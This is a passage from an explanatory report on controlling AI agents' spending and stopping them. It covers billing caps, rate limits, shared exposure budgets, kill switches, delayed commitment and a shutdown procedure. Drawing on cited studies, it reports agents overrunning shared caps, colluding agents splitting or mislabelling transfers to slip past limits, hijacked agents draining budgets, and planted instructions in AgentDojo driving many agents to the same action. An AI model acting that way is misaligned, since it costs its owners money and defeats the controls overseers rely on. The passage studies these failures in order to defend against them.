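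### Billing alerts and enforced caps

A developer at a small Mexican software firm reported on Reddit that someone had used the firm's key for Google's Gemini models to run up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours. The firm normally spent $180 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, which relies on the developer's account, reports that a Google representative initially indicated the charges would stand. Google Cloud customers could set budget alerts, but these only notify them that spending has passed a certain amount. The developer wanted Google to freeze the service until someone had reviewed the spike.

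An alert protects the customer even less when billing data arrive late. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a forum post about a $14,000 bill at a Brazilian family's tyre shop, the shop's representative complains that billing data took ten hours to appear. The thief in the Mexican case spent an average of about $1,700 an hour, so a ten-hour delay there would have cost about another $17,000 before the customer had a reason to act.

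In March 2026 Google introduced monthly caps that stop a project's spending. Stephen and Babar (2026) warn in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that the caps take about ten minutes to work and that customers pay for anything spent in the meantime. That is slow compared with the immediate count that RTS 6 requires, but a $500 cap would still have limited the bill here to roughly $790, since ten minutes at the thief's average rate cost about $290.

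Other companies followed over the summer. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) counts five launches of spending controls by OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Google between 18 June and 26 August, though this count comes from a software vendor's blog and depends on which controls are included. In July, Google Cloud also began testing a spending cap on individual services. Once spending reaches the cap, the service stays blocked until someone manually unblocks it, and email alerts at 50 and 80 per cent let the customer act before then (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts*).

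An ordinary rate limit can reduce the bill from a stolen key but doesn't cap it, so the owner also needs a limit on total spending. *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, another forum post, describes more than a billion unauthorised requests in about a month. Google's rate limits refused 99 per cent of them, but the remaining 1 per cent cost $6,909. If every request had succeeded at the same average price, the bill would have been around $690,000.

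Customers also have to check that a "limit" actually blocks requests. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI project cap that, according to its settings page, would reject requests once spending passed the monthly amount. Users later found that it no longer did. In *Project limits not being respected*, one user describes setting a $1 budget on a test project, receiving a warning email and continuing to make calls. A post in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes OpenAI's revised description of the budget as a soft threshold. OpenAI restored hard limits in July 2026, according to Baker. OpenAI's *Spend limits* now describes a separate switch for enforcing them, and customers who set an amount but leave the switch off get only an alert. Repeating the $1 test from time to time would show whether the limit still blocks requests.

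An enforced cap can also block requests before spending reaches the limit. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini customer reports that Google refused requests for hours while the account page showed ¥9,089 of spending. A business that depends on an agent needs a quick way to report such an error, or another way to do the work.

A provider's default spending cap is rarely a good substitute for one the customer sets. Anthropic's standard monthly caps are $500, $1,000 and $200,000, depending on the customer's tier. Google automatically raises its account-wide cap as a customer moves up its tiers. A small firm on a high tier could lose far more than it can afford before either company's cap stopped the spending.

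### Split traffic, useful bursts and synchronised retries

An agent with several keys can multiply its allowance if each key has its own throttle. Five keys with the earlier settings would allow 700 actions a minute instead of 140. FIA recommends setting venue limits on each session (each connection to the venue) because the source of the traffic is then easier to find. RTS 7 requires a limit for each member, which also covers a firm that opens more sessions. It makes sense to have both kinds of limit. Anthropic counts requests across a whole organisation, and Docker makes sub-agents share one budget so that an agent can't get more money by starting more of them.

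Neither arrangement helps if traffic bypasses the system that counts it. For example, a rate limit in the tyre shop's own software would not have applied to a thief who used the shop's key to send requests directly to Google.

Throttles also refuse legitimate bursts. A market maker may need to change all its prices within a second when news arrives, and a research agent may need to start 20 searches at once. If the throttle enforces 60 requests a minute as one a second, it will refuse most of those searches, even if the agent makes no other requests that minute. The owner can allow the burst by raising *b* to 20, and can keep the long-term rate the same by leaving *r* unchanged. Anthropic warns that a sharp rise in an organisation's traffic may trigger a separate limit, so the provider may still refuse a large burst.

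When many refused agents retry at the same moment, many of them can be refused again. Suppose 100 agents each send a request to a bucket with 20 tokens that refills at two a second. The gate accepts 20 requests and refuses 80. If all 80 agents wait ten seconds and try again together, the gate accepts another 20 and refuses 60. At this rate, clearing all the requests takes 40 seconds, and the gate issues 200 refusals. If the 80 agents instead waited for random times spread over those 40 seconds, about two would retry each second and most would succeed on their next attempt. Agents should also wait longer after each failure, in case the service is still overloaded.

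When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap, the API returns the same general error type as it does when requests arrive too fast, but without a suggested waiting time. Automatic retries fail until the next month begins or someone raises the cap. The response also includes a code specific to the spending cap, and the agent's software should check for that code and stop.

### Letting cancellations through

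The most dangerous mistake is to let new actions use up the allowance needed to cancel old ones. Suppose a faulty trading agent has 500 pending orders and an empty token bucket that refills at two tokens a second. If each cancellation uses a token, cancelling the orders one at a time will take more than four minutes, and longer if the agent keeps spending tokens on new orders. Any of the pending orders may trade during that delay, so the rate limit would prolong the harm.

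Cancellations should therefore be exempt from the throttle on new orders. They still need a limit, because the message cap in Article 15 of RTS 6 covers them, since a flood of cancellations can also overload a venue. But a firm can count them separately and set their limit high enough to clear everything pending. The kill function that Article 12 requires can't work if the firm's own throttle holds up the cancellations.

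Cancellations can have a separate allowance without becoming unlimited, because each pending order needs only one successful cancellation. The gate can refuse duplicates unless the first request has gone unanswered, so the number of cancellations depends on how many orders the throttle has already let through. A single "cancel all" command is better still, since it replaces 500 messages with one. FIA recommends making that command available over a separate connection so that a runaway algorithm's traffic can't block it.

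Spending caps for AI agents need a similar exemption. When a session reaches its budget, Anthropic refuses messages that would start new work but accepts interruptions and the results of tools that are already running. The exemption should be narrow. Cancelling a scheduled payment only stops money from being sent, so it can be exempt. But a refund moves money and needs its own limits, and an increase to a pending order should count as a new order.

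## Capping the combined exposure of many agents

Caps and throttles on individual agents don't limit what a group of agents can lose together. If a company lets each of fifty agents place orders of up to $50,000, one order from each can commit $2.5 million. On most days only a few agents buy, so nobody notices how much all fifty could spend. The combined allowance becomes a problem when the same news gives them all a reason to buy at once.

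*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a cumulative sum violation, in which every action complies with the rules but their total crosses a threshold. An agent that splits a large order produces the same pattern, but here it can happen without anyone trying to avoid a limit. To catch it, software has to keep a running total and attribute each action to the right organisation.

Agents can exceed a shared cap even when they can see the combined total. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks that arise between AI agents in companies, let agents handling customer contacts approve payments of up to $20, with a shared cap of $40 a quarter. The payments exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, several agents had made payments that were each within the $20 limit. In about two-thirds of the 48 runs, the agent that crossed the cap could already see the total of earlier payments. Only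 one agent acknowledged the cap, and only six had searched the company's policy, so many may not have known the rule.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested teams of three agents that shared an allowance of 20 commands. In five runs, ordinary teams used between 57 and 72 commands. Showing the agents a live count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit. No team exceeded it when software refused the 21st command. Splitting the allowance in advance, with 14 commands for one agent and 6 for another, also kept teams within the limit, and those teams made good progress on the task. The samples are small and come from one model and one task, but the differences are large. In an earlier trial, Heng's guard made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger while the evaluation counted shell commands.

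Quotas are the simplest way to enforce a shared limit, since each agent's gate can work alone. They suit two or three agents with predictable needs. With fifty agents, each share may be too small to be useful.

### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent handles one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure (money it can't get back) per trading day.

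The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. In 950 of them, each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing a purchase, which gives about 24 proposals in total. In the other 50, an alert about a supplier's rising prices makes it sensible for every agent to buy immediately, and the chance rises to 1 in 20, which adds about 125 proposals. The median purchase is about $15,000, well under the cap on each order.

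Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose an "irreversibility budget", a form of exposure budget, which caps the total loss that a group of agents could cause through actions already taken or reserved. The runtime, the software that runs the agents and carries out their requests, adds up the likely losses from all fifty agents and blocks any action that would take the total past the budget.

### Charging an action for its likely loss

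A company rarely loses the full price of a purchase, because it can often cancel the order, return the goods or resell them. In the simulation it recovers 75 per cent on average, but the amount varies. The budget therefore assumes a loss near the high end of the range for each purchase, since assuming the average would leave no margin for days when the company recovers less.

For an action *e*, the charge *c*<sub>γ</sub>(*e*) is the γ-quantile of the loss that remains after any recovery over a set period. With γ at 95 per cent, the loss should be no larger than the charge 95 times in 100. Traders call this quantile value-at-risk. In the simulation, the charge is 0.52 of the purchase price, about twice the average loss of 0.25.

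A $15,000 purchase therefore uses $7,800 of the budget. If the budget equals the $250,000 tolerance, 32 such purchases fit, using $249,600. A 33rd would bring the total to $257,400, so the runtime rejects it. At the average loss of 25 per cent, the 32 purchases lose $120,000, or 48 per cent of the tolerance.

Equal quotas would work badly here because each agent's share would be $5,000, too little for a single $15,000 purchase. Only a few agents need to buy on an ordinary day, and a shared budget lets them use what the others don't spend.

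The company could also count every purchase against the $240,000 limit at its full price. Only 16 purchases of $15,000 would fit, but their combined loss couldn't exceed the limit, because a buyer can't lose more than it paid. Counting only 0.52 of the price nearly doubles the number of purchases, but the company is then protected only if that estimate is right. For an owner with little data on past losses, the full price is the better starting point.

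The estimate is more useful when actions differ in how easily they can be undone. A cancelled draft order may cost nothing, while a signed long-term contract may be impossible to leave. A limit that counts both at face value blocks harmless drafts, and a limit on the number of actions gives the contract the same weight as a draft. With a mixture of refundable and final purchases, counting each purchase according to its type let the simulated agents buy 1.8 times as much by value as a face-value cap allowed. This ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike.

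### Reserving, confirming and cancelling

The runtime keeps a ledger for each agent, for each workflow (a group of agents working on one job) and for the organisation. An action must fit within all three budgets. In plain pseudocode, the check is:

```
charge = likely loss, priced by the runtime
lock the agent, workflow and organisation ledgers

for each ledger:
    if reserved + committed + charge > its budget:
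        unlock the ledgers and refuse the action

for each ledger:
    reserved = reserved + charge

unlock the ledgers and issue a reservation number
```

The lock is essential because two agents may ask at almost the same moment. Suppose $8,200 is left and each agent requests a $15,000 purchase, which carries a $7,800 charge. If both read the balance before either changes it, both charges will appear to fit. With the lock, the second agent reads the balance only after the first charge has reduced it to $400.

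A reservation holds part of the budget while an action is pending. When the action takes effect, the runtime confirms the reservation by moving the charge from "reserved" to "committed". If someone cancels the action first, the runtime releases the charge. It can also return a committed charge to the budget after successful compensation, such as a full refund. The table follows the organisation's ledger through several $15,000 purchases.

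| Event | Reserved | Committed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day begins | $0 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Agent 1 asks to buy | $7,800 | $0 | $242,200 |
| Agent 1's purchase goes through | $0 | $7,800 | $242,200 |
| Agent 2 asks to buy | $7,800 | $7,800 | $234,400 |
| Agent 2's order is cancelled in time | $0 | $7,800 | $242,200 |
| Another 31 purchases go through | $0 | $249,600 | $400 |
| Agent 40 asks to buy | Refused | $249,600 | $400 |

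The runtime has to ignore duplicate confirmations and restore the ledgers after a crash. Otherwise a repeated message could charge the same purchase twice, or a restart could make spent money available again.

The runtime also decides what type of action an agent is attempting. If agents chose the type themselves, a hijacked one might label an irreversible bank transfer "refundable" to get a lower charge. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a registry that identifies the type from the tool, the service's address and the format of the request. A receipt later confirms what happened. If the registry can't identify an action, the runtime applies the highest charge among the types it could be. The agent therefore gains nothing from a false label, but a mistake in the registry affects every agent that relies on it.

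### Results with correct charges

The researchers ran each arrangement 300 times. The "local gates", which check each agent's order size and rate, allowed every purchase, and the fifty agents together exceeded the company's tolerance in every run. With the exposure budget, they exceeded it in none of the 300 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as 1.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

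| Control | Agents | Loss as a multiple of tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Local gates | 50 | 2.4 |
| Local gates | 200 | 9.7 |
| Local gates | 1,000 | 48 |
| Exposure budget | 10 to 1,000 | About 0.48 |
| Halt triggered by losses, seen immediately | 50 | 1.03 |
| Halt triggered by losses, seen 50 steps late | 50 | 2.2 |

Local gates were safe with ten agents. The 48-fold figure is less surprising given that the researchers kept the tolerance at $250,000 while the number of agents grew from 50 to 1,000. A company that adds agents may also be able to afford larger losses, but it would have to notice that its combined allowance had grown, and the local gates would not show this.

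The halt stopped all purchases once observed losses reached $250,000. Even with immediate information, it acted slightly too late because the purchase that took losses to that threshold had already gone through. When the information was delayed by 50 steps, the halt prevented little of the loss because the whole burst of buying was no longer than the delay.

The researchers also had colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass the local gates. The local gates let all of it through, and losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The exposure budget allowed $459,000 of the transfer however finely the agents split it, because two orders of $5,000 carry the same total charge as one of $10,000. That is still a serious theft, and it used about $239,000 of the budget, leaving almost nothing for honest agents. Capping each agent at 5 per cent of the budget reduced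 the stolen amount to $200,000.

The simulation drew its losses from the same distribution that set the ledger's charges, so the charges were right from the start. The results show that the accounting works if the charges are right, but the simulation didn't test how well a company could set them.

### Useful work lost

The budget allowed every routine purchase before the alert but only 14 per cent of the purchases during the burst. Some of the refused purchases would have been good, since buying ahead of a price rise is often sensible. The burst used up the budget, so later routine purchases also had to wait until it reset.

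A larger budget reduces the number of refusals but soon becomes unsafe. A budget of twice the tolerance allows 64 purchases of $15,000, which together lose $240,000 on average. A slightly larger loss would exceed the $250,000 tolerance, which helps explain why losses did so in 33 per cent of simulated runs. A budget of half the tolerance still allowed 93 per cent of routine purchases, so a cautious owner could start there and monitor the refusals.

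Giving each workflow its own budget limits how much a faulty one can disrupt the others. In one test, a rogue workflow cut another's output to 48 per cent of normal. Capping each workflow at 60 per cent of the organisation's budget raised that to 89 per cent. The workflow budgets can add up to more than the organisation's, as long as the top ledger still enforces the organisation's total.

People can approve some of the refused purchases. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge approved purchases to a separate account so that they don't enlarge the ordinary budget. In the simulation, allowing up to 50 approvals per budget period let 93 per cent of purchases after the burst go through and added $75,000 of exposure. The simulation didn't test how carefully a person would examine 50 urgent requests.

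Each budget reset also gives an attacker a new allowance. In the simulation, 72 per cent of an attack got through when its purchases were spread over three budget periods. A longer-term budget can limit such attacks, but the one simulated, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either stopped ordinary work or had no effect.

### Wrong charges and wrong types

An exposure budget limits only the charges recorded in its ledger, and actual losses can be larger. When the researchers halved the charges, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32 per cent of runs, even though the ledger showed the agents within their limit. Doubling the budget gave almost the same result, because 64 purchases fit within the budget in both cases.

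Charges that are too high are easier to notice than charges that are too low. At four times the correct charge, agents carried out only 5 per cent of the value they proposed. The owner would quickly hear complaints and could look for the mistake, but nobody complains about a low charge until losses occur. Charges should therefore start high and fall only when receipts show that the company recovers more than expected.

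Recording an action under the wrong type has a similar effect to setting its charge too low. In another test, colluding agents made final transfers that the ledger recorded as refundable. They moved $1.0 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77 per cent of runs. The registry is meant to prevent this, but somebody has to update it when a supplier changes its refund policy or a service adds a new kind of request.

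Value-at-risk can also miss rare, severe losses. Suppose a deletion has a 4 per cent chance of costing $100,000 and otherwise costs nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so the ledger would allow any number of such deletions without charge. Yet forty independent deletions would have about an 80 per cent chance of causing at least one loss. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler note that expected shortfall is a sounder measure when risks are added together. It averages the worst outcomes, here the top 5 per cent of losses, so the ledger would charge $80,000 for each deletion. Expected shortfall seems a much better choice for data loss and other rare disasters.

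Some losses have no natural price. The paper suggests keeping separate budgets for money, data, availability and legal exposure where they can't be measured in the same unit, but it doesn't test this. It is easiest to start by capping agents that only spend money.

### Losses that rise together

The alert caused the most serious failure. When every agent buys during a price spike, all the purchases may later be hard for the company to resell. When the average recovery during the burst was reduced from 75 to 25 per cent, with charges unchanged, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 per cent of runs, although the ledger still showed the agents within budget.

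A normal $15,000 purchase loses $3,750 on average, while one made during the spike loses $11,250. If 18 of the 32 purchases occur during the spike, the total loss averages $255,000. The $7,800 charged for each purchase was cautious for normal conditions but too low for this mix.

Adding the charges does cover some cases where losses move together. If all 32 purchases always lost the same fraction of their price, the total would exceed $249,600 only when that fraction exceeded 0.52, which happens 5 per cent of the time. If the losses were independent, good and bad results would largely cancel out and the total would usually stay close to $120,000. The budget failed because the spike changed the range of likely losses and the charges didn't change with it. The 59 per cent applies only to days with such a spike, and we can't tell from the simulation how common those days are.

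Raising the charge during the spike helps only if the runtime detects the spike almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39 per cent of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than having no detector. Agents propose about 2.5 purchases per step during the burst, so in ten steps they make about 25 proposals, enough to fill most of an empty ledger.

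It is safer to group actions in advance by what they depend on, and the paper suggests declaring these groups for each workflow. For example, the company could put all purchases from one supplier in a separate ledger and charge them at full price. A spike in that supplier's prices could then cost no more than the ledger's limit, even if nobody detected it. The company would still have to guess which purchases share a cause, and it might miss that two suppliers depend on the same factory.

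Insurers face a similar problem, which they call "accumulation risk", when one cause produces losses across many policyholders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, judges this risk from AI to be low or manageable for now but predicts that it will grow as companies come to depend on a few model providers. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that too few AI catastrophes have occurred to estimate how strongly losses rise together, and recommends using cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases as substitutes. These can suggest a plausible stress test but probably not a precise charge.

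### Evidence from agent traces

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also looked for common behaviour in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. τ-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks, and AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can hijack them. The researchers labelled a tool call an external action if it pays, refunds, deletes, updates, sends or creates something. These made up 22 per cent of all calls.

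In repeated attempts at 165 τ-bench tasks, agents attempting the same task agreed far more often than they would by chance. The chance rate was estimated by shuffling the links between tasks and actions. This is weak evidence about a company's agents, because the attempts shared instructions as well as circumstances, and two agents asked to refund the same customer should issue the same refund.

The AgentDojo result is more informative because the agents had different tasks. It covers 35 hidden instructions, each of which appeared in at least 20 runs. On average, 84 per cent of the runs with a given instruction contained the same external action, and the lowest figure was 48 per cent. A single planted message could therefore make many of a company's agents act together, even if their usual work has little in common.

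Neither benchmark measures how often agents in real companies encounter the same trigger or how much money they lose when they do, so the paper's conclusion that correlated action is "the common case" goes further than its evidence allows. Agents built on the same model may also react alike to ordinary news, and giving them different names and budgets won't make their decisions independent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, argues that when agents share behaviour, part of their combined action can fail to average out.

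### An earlier budget for military agents

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, had already proposed an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each tool call *a* gets a score *ι*(*a*) from 0, for an action that anyone can fully reverse, to 1, for one that nobody can. An agent's total after *t* calls is

*I*(*t*) = *ι*(*a*<sub>1</sub>) + *ι*(*a*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *ι*(*a*<sub>t</sub>).

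When an agent's total reaches a level set by the commander, the agent has to pause until a person authorises it to continue. A group of agents also has a collective budget, which limits the sum of their individual totals. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have 5.0 points each but share a limit of 25.0. Without the shared limit, they could use 40 points between them.

The two proposals differ mainly in what they count. Sahoo's scores measure how hard an action is to undo and how widely its effects reach, but they have no unit such as dollars. Transmitting a weapons-release authorisation scores 1, so a drone could transmit four of them and still have part of its 5.0 budget left. A commander would need a separate rule to prohibit that. As with the severity scales described earlier, ten small actions may not be equivalent to one grave one, even if their scores add up to the same total.

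Sahoo's formula counts only calls the agent has already made, so the last one can take the total past the limit. A drone with 4.9 points could make a call that scores 1 and pause only at 5.9. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler prevent this by checking the total before the action. However, Sahoo requires agents to show the commander their planned calls and the points these would use, which gives a person time to object before the budget runs out. This would be useful for purchasing agents too.

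Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say a simple sum suits a few closely supervised agents but not a large group. But their own ledger also adds up charges, and it failed in the price spike because the charges stayed the same while the likely losses rose. The ledger's advantage is that its charges are in dollars, so they can be compared with actual losses and corrected. Sahoo's scenario is hypothetical, and Sahoo reports no test of whether its scores match real harm.

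An attacker could also use up the budget. Sahoo warns of "denial-of-governance" attacks, which trigger safety restrictions to stop agents from working. A hijacked purchasing agent could do the same by reserving the company's whole budget without buying anything. Separate limits for each workflow reduce the damage.

### Ledgers on several machines

The prototype ledger took a median of 2.6 millionths of a second to process a reservation and its confirmation, but it ran entirely in the memory of one computer. A company that runs agents in several data centres needs ledgers that survive crashes and lost connections, which is much harder.

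Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that some delay or refusal is unavoidable. Suppose two offices of a company know that their shared budget has room for one more purchase, and then the connection between them fails. To keep working normally, each office must approve a purchase if it has the only request. But neither can tell whether the other has a request too, so if agents ask in both, both approve and the company exceeds its budget. The company can be sure of staying within budget only if it assigns the remaining budget to one office in advance or refuses purchases until the connection returns.

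Dividing the budget between offices therefore keeps both working, but one may run out while the other has money it doesn't need. They can transfer unused money when they are connected. The sending office has to deduct the amount from its own ledger before the other can spend it, so that a failure partway through the transfer can't let both spend the same money.

Lost replies can also make agents exceed a shared budget, an error that is easy to make in ordinary software. Zhu and Wang describe a budget that allows two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply is lost. After a while the system assumes that A has failed and returns A's allowance to the shared budget. B spends it, and then A's original payment goes through, so the company has made three payments with a budget for two.

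The runtime must therefore keep A's charge in the ledger after a timeout. It can release the charge only if the payment gateway proves that it never accepted A's request and will reject it if it arrives later. If nobody can establish what happened, the charge stays in the ledger or the company permanently writes off that part of the budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest letting old reservations expire when agents hoard them, but for the same reason, this is safe only before the runtime has sent the request.

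Zhu and Wang prove that their method keeps the total within the budget under assumptions that many companies would find demanding. Every action must pass through the gateway, which must enforce a maximum charge for each one and give reliable answers about past requests. They exhaustively checked a limited version of the design and deliberately crashed a small two-process system to test recovery, but they didn't test the method in a working business.

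An ordinary supplier may be unable to provide the proof the method needs. If an agent emails an order and hears nothing, the charge has to remain until someone contacts the supplier. A later refund can also fail or cost money, so Zhu and Wang account for it as a separate action instead of erasing the original payment.

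## Cancelling pending actions and stopping an agent

An exposure budget can block an agent's next action, but it doesn't cancel the ones already pending. When an agent malfunctions, its owner has to cancel those actions and stop the agent from adding more. Trading firms have had to prepare for this for years, and their rules are a useful starting point for AI agents.

### The kill function in trading

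Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires an investment firm to have a kill function that, in an emergency, can immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders on any or all of the venues it uses. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients, so the firm must be able to cancel one client's orders on one exchange and leave the rest. Article 12 doesn't mention new orders, though, and a faulty program could replace the cancelled ones within a second. To work in practice, a kill function has to block new orders before it cancels the old ones.

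According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer from the EU markets regulator, a firm that trades shares, bonds and futures through separate systems does not need one button that covers them all. It can combine switches with written procedures, as long as a single decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset. For example, three operators could each cancel the orders in one system, but they would have to act on the same instruction without debating it. If one button does cover everything, ESMA suggests gradual procedures to limit the risk of disorder in the market.

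A firm's kill function may fail along with the rest of its systems, so the trading venue needs one too. Under Article 18 of the European Commission's RTS 7, a venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member is technically unable to delete them and asks the venue to do it. It must also be able to cancel them if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the market operator or the regulator has suspended access. Article 18 also requires venues to be able to cancel completed trades, but only when their own systems malfunction. A member whose program bought the wrong shares has to rely on the venue's cancellation policy or sell them.

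The owner of an AI agent should ask a bank or email service for a similar backup, such as a telephone line or a separate login. If the owner's own systems are down, they could use it to have the service cancel all pending actions.

Many exchanges offer a service, usually called cancel-on-disconnect, for lost connections, which Article 18 doesn't cover. The member's system and the exchange send each other short messages at regular intervals, and if the member's messages stop, the exchange cancels the member's waiting orders. This protects a firm that can no longer see or change its orders, but a brief network fault can also cause the exchange to cancel orders the firm still wants. The service would not have helped Knight, because its faulty router stayed connected throughout.

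The same method could be applied to AI agents in reverse. A payment service could hold an agent's payments and release them only while the owner's control system keeps renewing permission, say once a minute. If the control system crashes, the service stops releasing payments.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Once an action has taken effect, only compensation remains, and for some actions none exists.

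| State of the action | Example | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | A payment due for release tonight | Cancel it |
| Completed, with a way back | A hotel booking with a cancellation fee | Cancel the booking and pay the fee |
| Completed, with no way back | An email with a confidential file | Warn the people affected |

The owner may not know which row applies. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, completed or somewhere in between.

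In a saga, a method Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987, each step in a chain has a compensation planned in advance. If the third step fails, the software compensates for the second step and then the first. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) use a holiday booking to show the limits of sagas. An agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. It can get a refund on the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't unsend the email. A saga also needs a working compensation for every step, and a cancellation request can itself fail.

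### Delaying actions until the whole task is ready

The alternative is delayed commitment, in which software holds an action back until it is safe to make it final. Atomix, Mohammadi and colleagues' prototype, combines this with compensation. It carries out reversible actions, such as refundable reservations, immediately. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails and transfers, and tells the agent they are queued. It also holds changes that are easy to delay, such as writing a local file.

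When every call in the task has returned, Atomix seals the task so that the agent can't add anything. It then commits the task by releasing the held actions and treating the reservations as final. If a step fails before the commit, Atomix discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order. An owner who wants to stop the agent could trigger the same cancellation process.

Several agents may be working on one booking, so Atomix also checks for unfinished work. Each task *T* has a logical timestamp, *e*(*T*). Each resource *r*, such as the hotel booking, has a marker called frontier(*r*), which moves forward as earlier tasks finish. Task *T* can commit only if

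frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*)

for every resource that it read or changed. Otherwise an agent could email a confirmation of a booking that an earlier task was still changing.

In one test, Atomix released all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not, though this depends on the developer having correctly marked email as irreversible. The researchers also ran customer-service tasks from τ-bench while making 30 per cent of tool calls fail at random. With Atomix, GPT-4.1 completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving stray effects. With most of the alternatives, including sagas, it completed at most two. But it completed 16 with a method that restarts from saved checkpoints, so Atomix has no clear advantage in recovering from faults. It does have an advantage with emails and transfers, which restoring a checkpoint can't undo.

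Atomix leaves the developer to decide whether the held actions are acceptable. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on that decision. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, summarises the failures and prepares a message to the on-call team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but together they may send information derived from the key to people who shouldn't have it. Cordon keeps the message in an outbox, makes file changes in a temporary copy and records which earlier results each action came from. It checks the whole chain before releasing anything.

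Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows. Without protection, all 45 ended in an action that broke the rules. Controls that the researchers adapted from existing defences caught 14 in time, though a well-configured commercial product might catch more. Cordon caught all 45 and could undo local changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds. Tasks took roughly a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, excluding time spent waiting for human approval.

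Delay also causes problems. In the outage example, the on-call team might not hear about the problem until the agent had finished its investigation. Holding an action is also impossible if the agent needs the result for its next step. An agent that emails a supplier for a quote can't continue until the email has gone. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend making each transaction a phase of the job instead of the whole job. The agent could then send the request in one phase and use the reply in the next, but the owner could withdraw only the current phase.

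### Stopping an AI agent step by step

Most agents have some pending actions, some completed ones and several ways to start more. A sensible procedure closes off new actions first and deals with the old ones afterwards:

1. **Block new actions.** The gateway and outside services refuse every request from the agent except cancellations. If the owner cancels first, the agent may submit replacements.
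2. **Revoke credentials.** This closes routes that bypass the gateway. The owner has to revoke API keys and access tokens, and also end any open sessions, because a browser that has already logged in may not need the password again.
3. **Cancel queued jobs.** These include payments awaiting release, scheduled emails and scripts set to run later. The stopping software needs its own credentials for this, since the agent's no longer work.
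4. **Stop sub-agents.** Each may have its own credentials and queue, so the first three steps apply to it as well. The delegation records show which agents to look for.
5. **Cut access to the model.** The agent can then make no new decisions, even through a route that the owner has overlooked.
6. **Reconcile what took effect.** Staff compare the agent's log with the records of every service that it could reach.
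7. **Authorise a restart.** A named person confirms that someone has found the cause and dealt with unfinished work, then issues new credentials.

Software should carry out the first five steps within seconds, at the same time if possible. The order matters most if people have to do some of them by hand. Cutting off the model comes later because scripts and scheduled payments can continue without it. But if the agent has many routes that bypass the gateway, that step is worth moving to the front.

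Reconciliation takes longer because the agent's log may be wrong or incomplete. Suppose an agent was paying invoices when the owner stopped it.

| Agent's log | Bank's record | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Payment sent | Paid | Check the invoice, and ask for the money back if it was wrong |
| Payment sent | Waiting for release | Cancel it and wait for confirmation |
| Payment sent | Nothing | Count it as pending until the bank confirms that it will never accept it |
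| Nothing | Paid | Find the route that bypassed the log |

The last row is the most worrying, because there may be other payments that the agent's log doesn't show. The owner should keep every credential revoked until someone explains that row.

### Who can order a stop

A needless stop usually causes some delay, while a late one may do far more harm. Many people should therefore be able to stop an agent, but few should be able to restart it, because restarting is less urgent and needs more knowledge. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, argues that someone must be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting". Gulf News notes that technical staff may know how to disconnect a system while business and risk staff know what the interruption could affect, so the company should agree in advance who decides.

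An agent's operator should also decide what happens if nobody resolves an alert. Gulf News describes an OpenAI rule that, for the most severe monitoring alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Pausing by default is better than waiting for someone to feel certain that the alert is real, though 30 minutes is a long time for an agent that can spend money.

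How narrowly a stop can be targeted depends on attribution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause one session and alert its user, who may let the work continue after a false alarm. Pausing one session causes little disruption, so the monitor can do it often. But the user wants the task done and may dismiss the alert too quickly.

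A narrow stop also requires some idea of the cause. If one agent keeps paying the same invoice, the owner can stop that agent. If five agents start behaving oddly within a minute, the cause may be a shared model, a shared instruction or a planted message they all read. It is then safer to stop every agent that shares any of these and release them in small groups once someone has found the fault.

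### OpenAI's Control Room

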